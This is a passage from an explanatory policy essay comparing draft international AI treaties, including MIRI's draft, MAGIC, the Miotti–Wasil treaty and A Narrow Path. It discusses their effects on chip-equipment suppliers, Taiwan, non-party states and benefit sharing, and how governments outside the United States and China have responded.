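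This would give the United States and China, rather than the Netherlands, the final decision on many of ASML's sales. The United States would presumably keep blocking sales of the most advanced machines to China. China could retaliate by blocking sales to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and ASML might then be unable to sell machines for AI chips to anyone. It could still freely sell equipment for other chips to members, but the same machine can often make both kinds, and the draft leaves a full list of restricted equipment to an annex.

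No article compensates supplier countries for lost sales. Their best protection is that the agreement can't work without them, so the Netherlands or South Korea could demand a seat on the council before signing.

Existing suppliers would also get some shelter from competition. Scher and colleagues list keeping advanced chip supply chains within a small group of countries among the steps governments could take today, and the veto over machine sales would help do this. A country that hoped to build its own advanced chip factories would lose the opportunity, though this is hardly a burden compared with its position today.

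### Taiwan's position

Taiwan would find it hard to join as an ordinary member because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept routine and challenge inspections, much as it does for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This would cover inspections but not trade. The draft's first article allows only parties to own chip-making capabilities that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and under another article, the default is to refuse sales of chips and machines to non-parties. Read literally, these rules would stop ASML from supplying TSMC. The arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade, and ideally would also give it a member's right to file complaints and request inspections.

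Even then, Taiwan would be exposed in a way it isn't under its nuclear arrangement, which gives Beijing no formal role. China could veto every new machine for Taiwan's AI chip plants until they fell behind, without having to prove that Taiwan had broken any rule. Taiwan would need an exemption from that veto, and China would have little reason to grant one.

### States that stay out

The table compares an ordinary member with a non-party under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

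| Activity | Member without a council seat | Non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumed allowed, but tracked | Presumed denied |
| Buying machines to make AI chips | Needs American and Chinese consent | Presumed denied |
| Buying other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Needs the technical body's authorisation |
| Renting AI chips in a member's data centre | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed under monitoring |
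| Registering chips and admitting inspectors | Required | Not required |
| Doing restricted AI research | Monitored or banned | No duty, but members may not help with banned research |

The third row could affect everyday products such as phones and cars. A non-party's existing AI chips would also wear out. A country with 200,000 H100-equivalents of evenly mixed ages would have about 80,000 left after three years if chips lasted five years and it couldn't replace them.

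The draft still lets non-parties rent computing power over the internet. The chips would remain in a member's data centre, where the technical body could check that nobody was using them for banned training. Scher and colleagues add that members could, if necessary, bar non-parties from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

A small country with no data centres might therefore lose little by staying out, since it could rent the same chips as a member without accepting the research restrictions. Denying non-members all access to chips would give it a stronger reason to join, but might push a larger holdout towards smuggling or making chips where nobody could monitor them. Allowing rental is probably better as long as the monitoring works.

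Members also take on duties concerning states that stay out. According to MIRI, they need not enforce the ban on those states, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to enforce it. Brazil, for example, wouldn't have to investigate a non-member neighbour's data centres, but it couldn't obstruct sanctions against that neighbour or, in the extreme case, a strike. The draft encourages members to help detect dangerous projects in non-member states but doesn't require it.

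MAGIC would also withhold chips from non-parties. The Miotti–Wasil treaty has no special trade rule for non-parties, but its ban on transferring systems above the cap would stop members from supplying them to anyone.

### What the drafts offer in return

| Draft | Offer | Recipients | Is it a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Scientific results, later a share of economic gains | Signatories | Intended as one, but with no formula |
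| Miotti–Wasil treaty | Benefits of safe AI | The whole world | Only a duty to work on it in good faith |
| *A Narrow Path* | Safe, transformative AI in the final phase | The whole world | No, an aim |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None in the provisions | None | No |
| MIRI's draft | Chips under supervision | Members | Partly: approval of chip sales is the default |

MAGIC promises other states the most. Hausenloy and colleagues want to build benefit sharing into its governance, partly to give states that would otherwise be "sidelined in a technology race" a reason to join. The laboratory could begin with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If the laboratory found a cure for cancer, it could send the information to another country at almost no cost, though that country would still need factories and hospitals to use it.

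Later, the laboratory's general-purpose systems might automate a large part of the economy, and members would divide the gains equitably. If the gains were $100 billion a year and there were 190 members, an equal split would give each about $530 million. A split by population would give India about $18 billion, the United States $4 billion and Barbados $3.4 million. If shares followed the computing power that countries had before the moratorium, the United States might claim more than $70 billion. A government would need to know which rule applied to judge whether joining was worthwhile.

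Hausenloy and colleagues cite TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, which they say let developing countries obtain medicines developed in richer ones. The precedent is mixed, because TRIPS also required most developing countries to grant patents on medicines, and those countries had to campaign until 2001 for a clear declaration that they could override the patents.

The Miotti–Wasil clause is legally firmer but promises less. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* requires members to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. They could meet that duty by holding sincere talks that produced no such measures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause on nuclear disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about the results for decades. "Globally" also includes countries that never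 joined, so the clause gives no country a reason to sign.

*A Narrow Path* leaves the benefits until the Flourishing phase, which comes after the 20 years of Phase 0. The leaders who sign could retire long before then. A country that fears extinction might accept the delay, but one that mainly wants better hospitals probably would not.

MIRI's draft treaty mostly offers members permission to keep, buy and use AI chips, as long as inspectors can verify that the use is safe. Scher and colleagues describe this as a positive incentive to join. It is valuable to the United Arab Emirates, which wants large data centres, but worth little to a country that can't afford them. The draft doesn't require anyone to sell or lend that country chips, or to give it access to a model.

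Borrowing from nuclear safeguards, the preamble to MIRI's draft seeks to preserve access to the benefits of AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's preamble does for peaceful nuclear technology. But the nuclear treaty also has an article that recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another use it. MIRI's fifteen articles contain no equivalent. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to infrastructure as possible rewards. Their hypothetical staged path also includes pooled resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without programmes of their own. Adding pooled resources to the articles would make the draft more attractive to poorer states.

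### Why trade might persuade more states

Scholefield and colleagues consider joint research, benefit sharing and trade as incentives. They think benefit sharing and trade are the most promising, although their own treaty contains neither.

The case for benefit sharing is that AI resources and technology could attract states that aren't at the forefront. Sharing might also suit the leading states, because giving others access could increase the world market share of the leaders' companies. This makes the leaders more willing to share, but it also means that other states could become dependent on an American product. In 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, so a government has reason to ask for access that the supplier can't withdraw.

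The case for trade rests partly on research by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. Scholefield and colleagues also draw on a design by Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify states that comply with AI standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China adopted such a system, most other countries would find it costly to stay outside.

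Trade rules like these may be more persuasive than a vague promise of future wealth, because a government can immediately see what it would lose. They are also harsher on poor countries. A state might fail certification because it couldn't afford a regulator, and then lose AI products that its schools or hospitals used. The rules would need to include help for such states, perhaps from the regional institutes that Marta Ziosi and her co-authors recommend.

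### Two plans from outside the lead

The plan for multi-sovereign deterrence would shift much more of the burden onto the United States. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, supervise the largest training runs and share the resulting technology with members. The organisation would start with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed strategic industries for former enemies after the Second World War.

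Members could also act against the executive. A large enough minority could order a pause in AI development or switch off computing facilities remotely. The plan suggests a threshold of around 30% for a remote shutdown, or about 57 governments in an organisation of 190 states. Under MIRI's draft, that many governments could not force even an inspection.

As the situation stabilised, states would regain control of some computing power under quotas that took account of population and need. If the quotas for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were proportional to population alone, the US total would fall 94%, from 14.4 million to about 850,000. China's would rise from 2 million to about 3.5 million, and India would get slightly more than China.

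In return, followers would have to do any AI research above a set amount of computation at the organisation's sites and let the organisation monitor how they used its models. The bigger problem is getting the United States to agree. Under the plan, France, Britain, the EU and other willing states would form an open coalition and announce in advance what AI activity might make them intervene. The rationale is that leaders would be safer sharing control than frightening a nuclear-armed rival. That might help persuade Washington if the rival were Russia, but a threat from European allies would be hard to believe.

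*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. (Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum is not the David Abecassis who helped write MIRI's draft.) It proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together. At present, such a country can either rely on American or Chinese systems, whose owners may copy its data or cut off its access, or limit its use of them and fall behind economically and militarily.

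Abecassis and colleagues argue that open models don't solve this, because their licences may forbid military or commercial uses, and governments may stop the release of the most capable ones. A national champion would cost too much. They project that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten partners could split the 2028 bill at about $2 billion each. The partners could also try to recruit researchers with ties to their countries. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

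The partnership wouldn't have to match American spending, in their view, because Mistral and DeepSeek came close to the frontier for less. They concede that keeping up would probably require much more investment than the bridge powers have planned. The EU's five planned "gigafactories" should have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were only as fast as an H100 and all 500,000 could work together, they would reach MIRI's training limit in

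10^24 ÷ (500,000 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2,000 seconds,

or 34 minutes. A European government that signed MIRI's agreement would be giving up the main purpose of such a partnership.

The blueprint would help follower states by adding a competitor rather than by restraining the leaders. Without a treaty, that could protect its members from being cut off. It would also make a later halt harder, because the United States and China could no longer gain a couple of years by pausing together. Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier models to provide leverage in future negotiations. They are probably right, because a partnership with its own frontier model would have a strong claim to a seat on MIRI's council. But after spending tens of billions of dollars to catch up, its members might be less willing to stop.

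### What other governments have asked for

No government outside the United States and China has publicly endorsed any of these bargains. In their statements from late 2026, these governments mostly ask for testing, information and a voice. Nine governments had signed the Paris Call by 10 November, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make chip-making machines. The signatories promised far less than opening a factory to inspectors.

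In September, 21 leaders and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, which is closer to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but they did not call for a fixed training limit. Most of the burden of testing would fall on companies in the leading states.

Mia Mottley wants every country to develop and use AI on its own terms, which is harder to reconcile with the drafts. MAGIC would offer Barbados a share of the results, and MIRI's draft would let it use chips under supervision, but in both cases other governments would set the terms. The multi-sovereign plan would give Barbados more influence, but not complete freedom.

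MIRI and MAGIC would have chip-rich states withhold hardware from holdouts. Emmanuel Macron proposed at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they get access to markets. This would let importing countries use trade to put pressure on AI companies, most of which are American or Chinese. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market. Other states could do the same without waiting for the United States or China to sign anything, but a company willing to give up those customers could go on training larger models at home.
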